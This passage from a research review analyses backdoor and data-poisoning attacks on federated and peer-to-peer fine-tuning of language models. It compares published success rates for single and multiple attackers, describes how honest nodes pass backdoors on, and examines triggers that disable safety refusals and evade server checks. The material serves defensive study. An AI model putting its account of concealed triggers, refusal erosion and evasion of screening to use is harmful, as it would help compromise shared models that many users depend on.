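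((1/n) Σᵢ Bᵢ)((1/n) Σⱼ Aⱼ) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ BᵢAⱼ

The attacker's own product BₘAₘ appears once in this double sum, at a weight of 1/n². With ten participants, that is 1%, compared with 10% for a weight of 1/n. LoRA can be a weaker defence than this suggests, because Bₘ also appears in n − 1 cross terms, where it multiplies the other participants' A matrices. The terms containing Bₘ add up to (1/n)BₘĀ, where Ā is the average of all the A matrices. If the participants' A matrices are nearly the same, Ā is close to Aₘ, and the attacker's product enters at a weight of about 1/n.

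It helps to look at the changes within one round. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, expand the product for participants who all start from the same B and A and change them by ΔBₖ and ΔAₖ. The attacker's contribution is

(1/n)(ΔBₘA + BΔAₘ) + (1/n²)ΔBₘΔAₘ + cross terms

The attacker's change to either factor keeps the usual weight of 1/n when it is multiplied by the shared copy of the other factor, but the product of the attacker's changes to both factors has a weight of only 1/n². The attacker's change to each factor is also multiplied by the honest participants' changes to the other. The attacker didn't train with these cross terms, so they may weaken or distort the backdoor.

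Matrix A turns the model's internal representation of the text into r numbers, and matrix B turns these into a change in the layer's output. For a backdoor to work, A has to respond to the trigger, and B has to steer the model towards the attacker's chosen response. A starts with random values, as Zhao and colleagues describe in *ProtegoFed*, so it responds at least a little to almost any input. The attacker can therefore make some progress by changing only B, and this change enters the shared model with a weight of about 1/n.

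Even the worst case for the attacker may only delay the backdoor. Suppose A and B are single numbers, both close to 0 in the shared model, and the backdoor needs both to be 1. There are ten participants, and the nine honest ones leave both numbers unchanged. After the attacker's first round, A and B each average 0.1, so their product is 0.01. But the attacker starts the next round from these averages and can raise both numbers to 1 again. If it does this every round, the product is 0.17 after five rounds, 0.42 after ten and 0.77 after 20. If A had been fixed at 1 from the start, the product would be 0.41, 0.65 and 0.88 after the same numbers of rounds. This slow start may be another reason for the delay in Biswas and colleagues' experiments, since their nodes also average adapters.

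Several methods avoid the error in averaging, mainly because it can slow honest training. Participants can keep A fixed and train only B, or train B in some rounds and A in others, as *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) proposes. In Ma and colleagues' method, the coordinator divides the adapter into r channels, each consisting of a column of B and the matching row of A. In every round, participants train only the column or only the row of each channel. This leaves no products of simultaneous changes, so averaging the factors gives exactly the average of the products. The attacker's contribution would then have a weight of exactly 1/n, without the extra dilution or the distorting cross terms. More accurate averaging could therefore help a malicious participant as well as honest ones, although Ma and colleagues do not test backdoors.

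Factor averaging also complicates size limits. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so the size of one factor is a poor measure of how much an adapter changes the model. Biswas and colleagues therefore compare the products when they adapt an existing screening method to their network. Malicious training may still leave a recognisable mark on B. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) plotted changes to the B matrices in a model's first layer, and the malicious updates were visibly separate from the honest ones. But the malicious participants trained on harmful examples without a trigger and made up at least a fifth of the federation. The plotting method also used the known labels to find directions that separate the groups, which tends to make the separation look clearer.

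Low-rank adapters are sometimes harder to backdoor than full models. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compared the two on poisoned data without a federation. LoRA resisted backdoors up to 30% better on some datasets, including one of film-review sentiment, and about equally well on a dataset of grammatical judgements. It did worse when the poisoning aimed to damage general accuracy. Zhu and colleagues, whose attacker is the coordinator, found that a backdoor was noticeably harder to plant with adapters of rank 512 than with rank 1,024 or full fine-tuning. They suggest that the lower rank leaves less room for the backdoor and makes training harder.

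Neither experiment isolates the effect of averaging B and A separately, which would require comparing separate and exact averaging with the same attacker, rank and data. A low rank also does not by itself rule out a simple backdoor. In Zhao and colleagues' study of signal aggregation, adapters with a rank of only 4 still gave success rates above 90% when poisoned examples were scattered across all the participants' data. The failure with a single affected participant must therefore have had another cause, most likely dilution.

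## How far does one attacker get among honest participants?

Measured success rates for a single attacker range from 0% to almost 100%. The low rates come from federations of ten participants with a coordinator, and the high rates from networks in which the attacker supplies about a quarter of what each honest neighbour learns from. The attacker's share may not be the only reason for the gap, because the experiments also differ in their models, triggers, targets and length.

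### From one attacker to four

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for language models. Ten participants, one to four of them malicious, fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, by exchanging adapters. All ten took part in every round. Half of each attacker's examples contained a trigger, and the coordinator combined the updates with plain FedAvg. The target appears to have been a hostile answer, such as an insult in reply to a request for five musical instruments. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that produced it.

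| Trigger | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 13 | 15 | 73 | 71 |
| Three words in the same prompt | 37 | 24 | 62 | 92 |
| Any one of three words | 0 | 2 | 20 | 53 |
| A statement of the current year | 0 | 2 | 31 | 44 |
| A phrase naming a topic | 0 | 36 | 4 | 81 |
| Average | 10 | 16 | 38 | 68 |

With one attacker, only two of the five triggers had any effect, producing the hostile answer 13% and 37% of the time. None of the five models gave that answer without the trigger, so these rates reflect a weak backdoor.

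The averages rise with each added attacker, but the individual rows are erratic. Each rate is based on about 100 prompts, so a figure of 37% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. That is too small to explain why the rate for the topic phrase fell from 36% with two attackers to 4% with three. Training probably varies a good deal from run to run, and Chen and colleagues call the attacks unstable. They report one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated runs, so the zeros for a single attacker may also be partly luck.

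A lone attacker cannot easily make up for its small share by enlarging its update. The attackers in these tests enlarged theirs by a fifth. When Chen and colleagues doubled the updates, the shared model collapsed and repeated strings such as "2024 2024". Smaller models seem to tolerate much more. *BackFed* tested model replacement on an LSTM, an older kind of network, and ALBERT, a compact language model. Attackers who made up a tenth of all participants kept success above 95%, with little loss of ordinary performance.

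### How far to trust these numbers

The models that Chen and colleagues trained without a defence may have been badly damaged. Their reported perplexity under FedAvg was about 256,000. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text and equals e raised to the average loss per token. Random guessing among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. Biswas and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with one attacker and no defence, and their loss of 1.24 on held-out text corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.4.

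Either the calculation contains an error or the model could barely write. If the model could barely write, a 0% rate without the trigger would mean little, because a model that writes nonsense wouldn't produce insults anyway. A perplexity figure for a federation without an attacker would help to show which explanation is right, but Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include one. It also doesn't give separate figures for one attacker, so the damage may have occurred only in runs with several attackers.

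They make a plainer error about data diversity. They write that differences between participants' data substantially strengthen the attack, and quote an average success rate of 61.82% for the most diverse setting, but their table gives that figure for the second most diverse setting. If anything, diversity weakened the attack. The average success rate was 56% with the most diverse data, rose to 62%, 68% and then 73% as the participants' data became more alike, and fell to 66% when everyone drew from the same distribution.

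Even this trend depends mostly on one trigger. The trigger that used any one of three words succeeded on 6% of prompts when the data was most diverse and on 50% when the data came from one distribution. The other four triggers averaged nearly the same in the two settings, at 68% and 70%.

Two smaller discrepancies matter for comparisons with other work. Chen and colleagues report 20 rounds in the main text but ten in the appendix. They also give an average success rate of 38.33% for attackers who poison a fifth of their data, but the entries in their table average 28.33%. One attacker does so much worse than four that the general pattern holds despite these problems, but the exact rates for one attacker are much less reliable.

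### Poisoned data in honest hands

Zhao and colleagues measured even lower success when one participant in ten held poisoned examples. They used the federation described earlier, in which honest participants unknowingly hold examples poisoned by an outsider. They fine-tuned Llama 2 or Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions. The poisoned examples paired either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string of letters with the outsider's chosen output. Training lasted 100 rounds, and each participant trained on its whole dataset once per round.

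A tenth of each affected participant's examples contained the trigger. The attack's success rate rose from below 1% with one affected participant to more than 60% with four of the ten, while accuracy on ordinary questions remained fairly stable. With all ten affected, the success rate ranged from 93% to almost 100%, depending on the model, the questions and the trigger.

A run that poisoned only 2% of every participant's examples helps to separate the effect of weaker dilution from that of more poisoned data. The attack's success rate still exceeded 70%. If the participants' datasets were equal in size, poisoning a tenth of the data held by four participants poisoned 4% of the federation's data, so spreading half as much poison over all ten worked at least about as well. Zhao and colleagues also found that the smallest proportion of poison needed for 60% success fell as the number of affected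 participants rose.

A likely reason is that extra poisoned examples have diminishing returns within one participant. Once its local model has learned the trigger, more examples add little to its update, and averaging still shrinks that update to a tenth of its size. A second affected participant adds another update in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues call the ratio with which they followed the build-up the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. With Δ∥ for the part of the combined update along the estimated backdoor direction and Δ⊥ for the remainder, it is

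BSNR = ‖Δ∥‖² / ‖Δ⊥‖²

If the part along the backdoor direction has length 1 and the remainder has length 2, the ratio is 1/4. A high ratio means the backdoor accounts for much of what the shared model learns in that round.

The ratio rises early because the model almost never gives the outsider's output at first, so every affected participant pushes the model strongly in the same direction. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the link between trigger and output fastest. The long decay follows once the model has learned the link, because affected participants then send updates much like everyone else's.

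The peak rose until about half the participants were affected, then fell. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the measurement, because the clean participants' average update becomes an unreliable reference when few of them are left.

The theory fits only roughly. If a share ρ of participants all push equally hard towards the backdoor, the average push has a length proportional to ρ and a squared length proportional to ρ². Zhao and colleagues instead argue that the ratio grows in proportion to ρ, and their measurements are roughly linear. The ratio is also least reliable when only one participant is affected, because the estimated direction then depends on a single update, including everything else unusual about that participant's data.

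A malicious participant could exceed their result of less than 1% because, unlike an honest one, it can choose how much of its data to poison and change its training to favour the trigger.

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) found a similarly weak effect from deliberately poisoning an image model. Ten participants trained only the last layer of a network that recognises sketches, and each attacker added a small white pattern to a fifth of its drawings. After 50 rounds, one attacker had a success rate of 0.73%, compared with 0.42% without an attack. Three attackers reached 22%, five reached 31%, and all ten reached 55%. These rates were still rising when training ended. The attackers could not alter the rest of the network, which limited how well the model could learn to recognise the pattern.

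### How honest nodes become carriers

A single attacker was much more successful in Biswas and colleagues' 16-node peer-to-peer network, where it planted a refusal backdoor over 24 rounds of training. The table shows success rates without any defence, averaged over the last three rounds.

| Model and training data | Average at the attacker's three neighbours | Worst-hit honest node in each of three runs |
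|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48% | 70%, 85%, 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53% | 57%, 65%, 67% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 63% | 67%, 100%, 48% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60% | 88%, 42%, 90% |

When the neighbours rejected every malicious adapter, they refused fewer than 2% of the same kind of prompts, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all the refusals. The 78% given earlier for the worst-hit honest node is an average over the last round of the three Llama 2 runs on Alpaca. Those runs vary widely, and in one the neighbours averaged only 31%. Each node answered 20 test prompts per round, so results for single nodes are fairly rough.

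No honest node trained on a poisoned example. The attacker's neighbours acquire the backdoor by averaging, and pass it on in their own adapters. Suppose the attacker's adapter has a backdoor strength of 1, everyone else's is 0, and training neither adds to nor removes the backdoor. After one round, each neighbour has averaged four adapters and ends at 0.25. In the next round, a clean node that averages one of these adapters with three clean ones ends at 0.0625. That node has never exchanged anything with the attacker, but it now carries a weak copy of the backdoor and will share it too.

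Meanwhile, the attacker's neighbours receive another full-strength copy of the backdoor. If their other neighbours were still clean after the first round, the backdoor's strength in their adapters rises to (1 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.31. From then on, some of the adapters they receive from honest nodes also contain traces of the backdoor, so those nodes dilute it less and less.

This slow build-up fits the ten or so quiet rounds at the start of the attack. The worst-hit node stayed near the level of an attack-free run slightly longer, for about twelve rounds. An organisation that tested its model then and found nothing could already have been passing on the backdoor.

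*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) describes the same process with an epidemic model. Clean nodes are susceptible, malicious updates infect them, and local training on honest data acts as recovery. If honest training removes a share λ of the backdoor per round and nodes have d neighbours on average, the influence of one malicious injection is multiplied by roughly (1 − λ)/d with each exchange. For λ = 0.1 and d = 3, the factor is 0.3, so less than 3% of the original influence remains after three exchanges. But the attacker injects the backdoor again in every round, and the contributions accumulate.

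An experiment with image classifiers supports the idea that honest nodes spread the backdoor. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) also uses 16 nodes with three neighbours each and a single attacker. The attacker's direct neighbours picked up the backdoor first, with attack success rates above 80%. It then spread through the rest of the network, even when nodes rejected most of the malicious updates. Accepting one occasionally was enough, presumably because a node that has the backdoor can pass it on without further contact with the attacker.

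### When nodes exchange answers instead of weights

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied decentralised training without weight averaging. The nodes use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and learns from the better ones. They send each other the answers as text, and each node trains its own model on all of them.

A simple rule gives each answer a reward r, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares the answers to the same question:

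A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every word in an answer if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. Because the reward depends only on the result, a malicious node can send a correct solution with an unwanted sentence in the middle, and honest nodes learn the sentence along with the solution.

The attack is strongest while the honest models are still bad at the task. For example, a group of 12 answers might include three malicious ones, all correct. If the nine honest answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and each malicious answer gets an advantage A of 1.73. If six of the honest answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and A drops to 0.58. Blagoev and colleagues found that most of their attacks took longer to succeed when they moved from models with 1.5 billion weights to better ones with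 3 billion.

In the main experiments, one of four nodes was malicious. Within about 40 training iterations, almost all the honest models' answers contained an arbitrary phrase the attacker had planted. In a second attack, about 90% of answers contained the false sum 2 + 2 = 5 or its equivalent for multiplication. In a third, on a programming task, just over half imported a code library the attacker had chosen. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the model more expensive to run.

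Unlike the backdoors described so far, these behaviours have no secret trigger. The arbitrary phrase appears in ordinary answers, so anyone who reads a few will notice it. The false sum is somewhat harder to find because it appears only where a problem calls for that calculation, but a test with such problems would reveal it. The model also doesn't have to learn to behave normally when a trigger is absent. A success rate near 100% for the phrase is therefore not comparable to the same rate for a hidden refusal.

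A refusal backdoor would probably spread poorly through this channel. A refusal contains no correct result, so it earns no reward, and training makes it less probable. And if all the nodes answer the same agreed questions, the attacker has no obvious way to insert its trigger into them. But Blagoev and colleagues did not test hidden triggers.

### Why the results disagree

The table below compares the main settings. The poisoned share is the proportion of all training data in the federation or network that is poisoned. Where the studies don't give totals, it is calculated assuming datasets of equal size.

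| Study | Attacker's weight | Length of training | Poisoned share | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one attacker | 1/10 | 10 or 20 rounds | 5% | Hostile answer | 0–37% |
| Chen and colleagues, four attackers | 4/10 together | 10 or 20 rounds | 20% | Hostile answer | 44–92% |
| Zhao and colleagues, one affected | 1/10 | 100 rounds | 1% | Chosen output | Below 1% |
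| Zhao and colleagues, four affected | 4/10 together | 100 rounds | 4% | Chosen output | Above 60% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, one attacker | About 1/10 | 50 rounds | 2% | Wrong image label | 0.7% |
| Biswas and colleagues, one attacker | 1/4 at each neighbour | 24 rounds | 1–2% | Refusal | 48–63% at neighbours |
| Blagoev and colleagues, one attacker | 1/4 of all answers | 100 iterations | Up to 25% of answers | Phrase, false sum or code | Over 50% to nearly 100%, no secret trigger |

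**Weight in the average** explains the broad pattern. A lone attacker with a tenth of the weight had little success, and one with a quarter had much more. Two of the studies used the same model, the same instruction data and the same rare word as a trigger. In Chen and colleagues' federation, the trigger worked on 15% of prompts when attackers had a fifth of the weight and on 73% when they had three tenths. In Biswas and colleagues' network, it worked on 48% with a quarter of the weight.

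The match is inexact because Chen and colleagues' attackers enlarged their updates by a fifth, which brought their effective weights closer to 24% and 36%, and because the targets were different. The attacker in the peer-to-peer network also had two advantages. It discarded the adapters it received, which kept its own copy of the backdoor at full strength, and honest nodes that became infected added to its influence. Biswas and colleagues do not report how far the backdoor spreads without a defence when the attacker merges its neighbours' adapters as honest nodes do, so it is unclear how much of the 48–63% depends on the attacker discarding them.

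The shape of the network matters partly because it sets the attacker's weight in each neighbour's model. With equal averaging, that weight is 1/3 in a ring and 1/16 in a fully connected network of 16 nodes. Shape also determines how many nodes the backdoor has to pass through to reach a distant participant. The existing results cannot separate these effects because both experiments with 16 nodes gave every node three neighbours. According to *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), research on malicious nodes usually treats their position as a secondary detail.

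The number of rounds cannot explain the differences between studies. Zhao and colleagues trained for the longest and recorded less than 1% for a single affected participant, while the peer-to-peer attack succeeded within 24 rounds. The number of rounds does matter within a given setting, though. If Chen and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, their three zeros for one attacker might be like the quiet period in the peer-to-peer runs, and the same attack could have succeeded with more rounds.

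Across studies, the share of data that is poisoned poorly predicts whether an attack succeeds. About 1% of all the data was poisoned both in Biswas and colleagues' Alpaca runs and in Zhao and colleagues' case with one affected participant, but the results were opposite. Within one setting, poisoning more data does help the attack. In Chen and colleagues' federation with four attackers, average success rose from 28% to 75% as the poisoned share of the attackers' data grew from a fifth to four fifths.

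The data that honest participants hold can matter more than the number of attackers or their total weight. Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested an attack without a trigger, in which malicious participants labelled all their drawings of circles as doughnuts. Five attackers with half the total weight had no effect because they held only 21% of the circles, and honest participants' correctly labelled circles outweighed theirs. Three attackers with a third of the weight held 64% of the circles, and the model mislabelled 13% of circles. Honest data would similarly counteract a trigger that is common in it.

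**The target behaviour** sometimes makes a large difference. With four attackers and Llama 2, Chen and colleagues measured average success rates of 68% for hostile answers and 61% for refusals, with rates close to zero when the trigger was absent. For misclassification, the rate was 72% with the trigger and 45% without it, so the trigger added only 27 percentage points. Refusals did not spread more easily than hostile answers, which counts against the idea that the peer-to-peer attack succeeded because a chat model can already refuse.

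The base model seems to matter at least as much as the number of attackers. When four malicious participants used the same attacks to make models give hostile answers, the average success rate was 68% for Llama 2, 34% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Mistral. The gap between Llama 2 and Mistral is larger than the gap between one attacker and three in the Llama 2 tests. Most single-attacker results come from Llama 2, so they may overstate the danger for other models.

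## Can the trigger switch off a model's refusals?

A trigger can apparently make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, but there is less evidence for this than for planted refusals or insults. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, a single malicious participant succeeded 80% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' federation, four attackers made the model comply almost as often without the trigger as with it, so they had weakened its refusals in general and planted hardly any backdoor.

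### Why compliance differs from a planted reply

To plant an insult, an attacker has to teach the model a reply that it would otherwise almost never give. Making the model comply with unsafe requests takes much less new learning. A chat model acquires most of its knowledge of fraud or weapons in pre-training, and safety training then teaches it to decline requests for that knowledge. The attacker only has to weaken this tendency to decline. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack trains a general tendency to comply rather than a specific output, and that this tendency can appear without any trigger.

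Honest participants may even help the attacker. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, argue that honest training on ordinary questions and malicious training on harmful ones have similar goals, since both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. If so, part of what the attacker wants is in the task part of the updates, which averaging preserves, rather than the backdoor part, which averaging dilutes. Ye and colleagues compared the directions of all the updates in round 100 of one run with four malicious participants out of ten, and the malicious updates did not form a separate group.

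Refusals can also be weak without an attack. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a study of attacks that make models refuse chosen topics, first tested federated training on general instructions without an attacker. The model scored 38.5 for safety when participants used no safety data, and 95 when 3% of their examples were safety data. Its helpfulness was practically the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues, also testing without an attacker, found that the share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 66% to 42% when participants replaced half of their chat data with programming exercises.

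### Attacks without a trigger

Ye and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker can do without a trigger. Ten participants fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training, so the model had to learn its refusals from the honest participants' chats. The three malicious participants trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The coordinator picked three of the ten participants to train in each of 100 rounds.

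The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered safely, according to MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The last column gives this percentage after the coordinator fine-tuned the attacked model on 1,000 more examples, a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals written by another language model.

| Honest participants' data | Malicious participants' data | No attacker | Three attackers | After safety tuning |
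|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | Existing dataset | 66.2 | 26.0 | 84.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Machine-generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 83.1 |
| WildChat | Existing dataset | 43.3 | 12.3 | 82.1 |
| WildChat | Machine-generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 72.5 |

The abstract gives somewhat different figures. Its 70% reduction in safety is probably relative, since the largest drop in the table is 55 percentage points. It also gives 4 points as the most that existing defences recovered. The best of them recovered about 5 points in these four settings according to MD-Judge, and one recovered 15 by a cruder measure that looks for typical refusal phrases. Safety tuning recovered up to 72 points, slightly more than the 69 in the abstract.

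A study could call the same model fairly safe or mostly unsafe depending on which judge it used. For the model trained on WildChat without an attacker, the phrase search counted 79% of answers as safe, while MD-Judge counted only 43%.

A lone attacker was surprisingly effective. On the phrase measure, again with WildChat, the safe share fell from 79% to 55% with one malicious participant, 36% with two, 39% with three and 34% with four, so one attacker did more than half the damage that four did. The number of attackers mattered much more for the success of planted insults in Chen and colleagues' federation. Two of the defences didn't help against the lone attacker either. The safe share with them was 48%, lower than with plain averaging.

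These figures seem to come from single runs, and the random selection of participants adds variation. One attacker among ten would take part in about 30 of the 100 rounds, with a third of the weight each time, and the final model may depend on whether the attacker was picked near the end.

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack!*, started from four safety-trained chat models, each of which complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Fifteen participants, of whom none, one or five were malicious, fine-tuned the models on medical exam questions or mathematics problems. With malicious participants present, compliance mostly passed 70% by round 20 when the participants trained LoRA adapters. It typically ended between 40% and 60% when they used either of two methods that train far fewer weights. LoRA also improved the models' medical accuracy more than these methods did.

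In another test, three malicious participants trained alongside nine honest ones and then left. By then, compliance had risen to as much as 57% on one set of harmful requests and 65% on another. It barely changed while the honest participants kept training on medical questions. The toy model's honest pull λ would be close to zero here, because medical exam questions rarely call for a refusal. When participants with safety data took over for the last few rounds, compliance fell below 10%, but one of the models lost up to 3% of its accuracy on medical questions and 20% on mathematics.

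### The gap between triggered and untriggered compliance

None of these attacks is a backdoor, because the model complies whoever asks and however they phrase the request. To show that a trigger matters, we need the difference between two rates on the same harmful requests:

gap = compliance with the trigger − compliance without it

Chen and colleagues report both rates for five triggers, with four malicious participants out of ten. Their text swaps the two column labels, which must be a mistake, because it would mean that Llama 2 insults users in reply to most ordinary questions and stops when the trigger appears. The table below gives percentages for undefended models.

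| Model and target | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unsafe compliance | One rare word | 44 | 48 | +4 |
| Llama 2, unsafe compliance | Three words in the same prompt | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Llama 2, unsafe compliance | Any one of three words | 47 | 44 | −3 |
| Llama 2, unsafe compliance | A statement of the current year | 45 | 57 | +12 |
| Llama 2, unsafe compliance | A phrase naming a topic | 40 | 43 | +3 |
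| Qwen 2.5, unsafe compliance | Average of all five | 29.6 | 32.4 | +2.8 |
| Mistral, unsafe compliance | Average of all five | 51.3 | 42.9 | −8.4 |
| Llama 2, hostile answer | Average of all five | 1.0 | 68.1 | +67.1 |

The rare word barely changed how often Llama 2 refused, although it worked well as a trigger for insults. With so few test prompts, two rates near 45% can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance, so even the 12-point gap for the year trigger could be chance. Mistral complied less often when the trigger was present. Its compliance fell most with the three scattered words, from 64% to 43%, perhaps because those words made the requests harder to understand.

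Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness in the models' answers widens the differences between the two conditions. That may explain why those differences vary so much, but not why the untriggered rates are so high. The more likely cause of the high rates is that the model learned from the attackers' examples to comply with harmful requests without learning to do so only after the trigger.

Results from the paper's defence support this explanation. When suspicious updates were screened out, Llama 2's untriggered compliance dropped from at least 40% to at most 1% for every trigger, so the malicious updates, rather than the honest participants' training, had caused most of the erosion. But the screened model still complied 21% of the time with the year trigger, compared with 0% without it. That 21-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap in the undefended model and much harder to put down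 to chance.

All the figures measured without a defence may be unreliable. Chen and colleagues report extreme perplexity, which suggests that some of their models could barely write coherent text. They take their success measure from an existing benchmark and do not describe how it detects compliance. If it only checks for refusal phrases, it would count nonsense as compliance, with or without the trigger.

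The gap between the compliance rates with and without the trigger can mislead when reported alone. Suppose a trigger multiplies the odds of compliance by seven. If the model complies with 1% of requests without the trigger, the rate rises to about 7%, a gap of 6 points. From 50% it rises to about 88%, a gap of 38. From 95% it rises to 99%, a gap of 4. The trigger is equally strong in all three cases, but the gap is largest in the one where the model already complies with half of requests without it. Studies should therefore give both rates.

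In principle, a trigger can make a model behave much less safely. When Ersoy and colleagues attacked a model whose layers were split between participants, the trigger cut the share of aligned answers from 80% to 6%.

### One participant, three models

*Ghost in the Cloud*, by Tang and colleagues (2026), has the strongest reported result for a single attacker in federated or geo-distributed training. One adversarial participant planted a trigger in three widely used safety-aligned models, with an attack success rate of 80%, a detection rate of 7% and no loss of performance on the intended task. Tang and colleagues designed the attack to pass two server checks, one on task performance and one on the answers uploaded models give to harmful requests.

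The reported figures differ between versions of *Ghost in the Cloud*. The abstract of a 2025 workshop version also opens with a single malicious participant, but its results are for "a few attackers", who exceeded 70% success on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with detection below 5%. A blog post on the accepted version lists Llama, Qwen and Mistral as the models and gives success rates of 74% to 93%, again with detection below 5%. The success rates are broadly compatible if 80% is a typical value and the settings changed a little, but that doesn't explain why detection is 7% in one source and below 5% in the others.

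The 2026 abstract doesn't say how many participants or rounds there were, and both affect how alarming the result is. With four equal participants, the attacker would have a quarter of the weight, as in the peer-to-peer network where a planted refusal spread well. With 50 equal participants, the attacker would have only 2%, and an 80% success rate would be far more surprising.

The abstract also doesn't give the compliance rate without the trigger. The low detection rate is indirect evidence that this rate was small, because one of the checks put harmful requests to the uploaded models, and a model that answered many of them should have failed. But failing depends on a threshold, so a model that answered some of them could still pass. If untriggered compliance was 5%, the trigger adds 75 points and the backdoor is strong. If it was 40%, roughly as in Chen and colleagues' undefended models,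 the trigger adds only 40 points, and much of the reported success comes from a general weakening of the model's refusals.

Both Chen and colleagues and Tang and colleagues wanted the model to keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent. Chen and colleagues' training data paired such requests with refusals, but their undefended models still complied with many of them. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues adapted general data-poisoning attacks, whereas Tang and colleagues designed theirs for this particular target. Together, the results suggest that a trigger for unsafe compliance is possible, but that it is hard to confine the compliance to requests containing the trigger, and an attacker may end up with a generally unsafe model even when the training data includes refusals.

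### What the attacker gains from a trigger

An attacker who only wants a less safe model doesn't need a trigger. Adding one makes the attack harder, because the model has to learn to comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger while still refusing very similar requests that don't.

The main benefit of a trigger to the attacker is that it conceals the damage. Anyone can find a general weakening of refusals by sending the shared model a few hundred harmful requests, and the coordinator can then repair much of it, as Ye and colleagues did. A backdoored model would do well on the same test because none of the requests contains the trigger, so the coordinator would see less reason to intervene.

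General erosion of refusals does give the attacker one advantage, deniability. Honest fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a consortium that finds its model too compliant may blame the medical or programming data and never suspect a participant. A rare word that reliably unlocks harmful answers would be much harder to explain as an accident.

Unlike a model whose refusals have been eroded for everyone, a backdoored model also complies with harmful requests only from users who know the trigger, provided that ordinary users won't type it.

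A participant that only wants harmful instructions has little reason to plant this backdoor, because it already has a copy of the shared model and could remove the refusals from that copy. The attack makes more sense if the participant wants to use a copy that another organisation runs, for example one connected to private records, or wants to embarrass that organisation by making its product misbehave on demand. It also makes sense for an outsider who has broken into a participant's training job and will later have access only to the public service.

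### Separating a backdoor from general erosion

Researchers who know the trigger can separate the possible causes by testing three models on the same harmful requests: the starting model, a model that the federation trained without an attacker, and the attacked model. Let S, C and A be their compliance rates, with a subscript 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Then:

- C₀ − S₀ is the erosion from ordinary fine-tuning;
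- A₀ − C₀ is the general erosion that the attacker adds;
- (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀) is the effect of the backdoor.

The last line subtracts C₁ − C₀ because the trigger text may change the answers of a model that nobody attacked. Mistral may be an example, since it complied less when the prompt contained stray words.

Suppose the starting model complies with 3% of harmful requests. After honest fine-tuning, it complies with 15% without the trigger and 17% with it. After fine-tuning that includes the attacker, those rates are 25% and 85%. Without the trigger, ordinary fine-tuning therefore raises compliance by 12 percentage points, and the attack raises it by another 10. Adding the trigger to requests raises the attacked model's compliance by a further 60 points, of which 2 come from the trigger's wording and 58 from the backdoor. Someone who reported only the 85% would wrongly attribute all of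 it to the trigger.

Each published study supplies part of this comparison. Chen and colleagues report A₀ and A₁ but no model trained without an attacker. Ye and colleagues report C₀ and A₀ and use no trigger. Li and colleagues also report S₀ and include runs without malicious participants.

Another test is to replace the trigger with other text of the same length and kind, such as a different nonsense word or another year. If the model complies just as often, it has probably learned to react to odd prompts in general. Researchers also need to check that the answers are coherent and harmful, preferably by having people read a sample, because a phrase search does not distinguish helpful answers from gibberish.

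Detecting a small difference takes more prompts than most studies use. With separate sets of prompts, a study would need about 2,400 per condition for a good chance of telling 44% from 48%. Chen and colleagues' figures are based on roughly 100, which would be enough to make a 60-point gap unmistakable. Using the same requests with and without the trigger lowers the number needed, because the comparison then cancels out differences in how easy requests are to refuse.

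## Does the backdoor outlast the attacker's departure?

An attacker may leave before training ends. A hospital might lock out an intruder, an employee might change jobs, or the consortium might expel a participant. Training then continues on honest data only, and the backdoor usually fades. In small language models, this has taken from about ten rounds to more than 500. There seem to be no published measurements for billion-parameter models trained through adapters, the kind a federation of institutions would normally use.

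### How to measure a lifespan

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, a study of long-lasting backdoors, introduced the lifespan as a measure. Let s(t) be the attack success rate t rounds after the attacker's last round, and κ a chosen threshold, usually 50%. The lifespan is then

L(κ) = the largest t for which s(1), …, s(t) are all above κ

If the backdoor's success rate is 90% in the first round after the attacker leaves, 70% in the second and 45% in the third, its lifespan at a threshold of 50% is two rounds. Zhang and colleagues say they raised the threshold to 75% for tasks with only two labels, where guessing already succeeds half the time.

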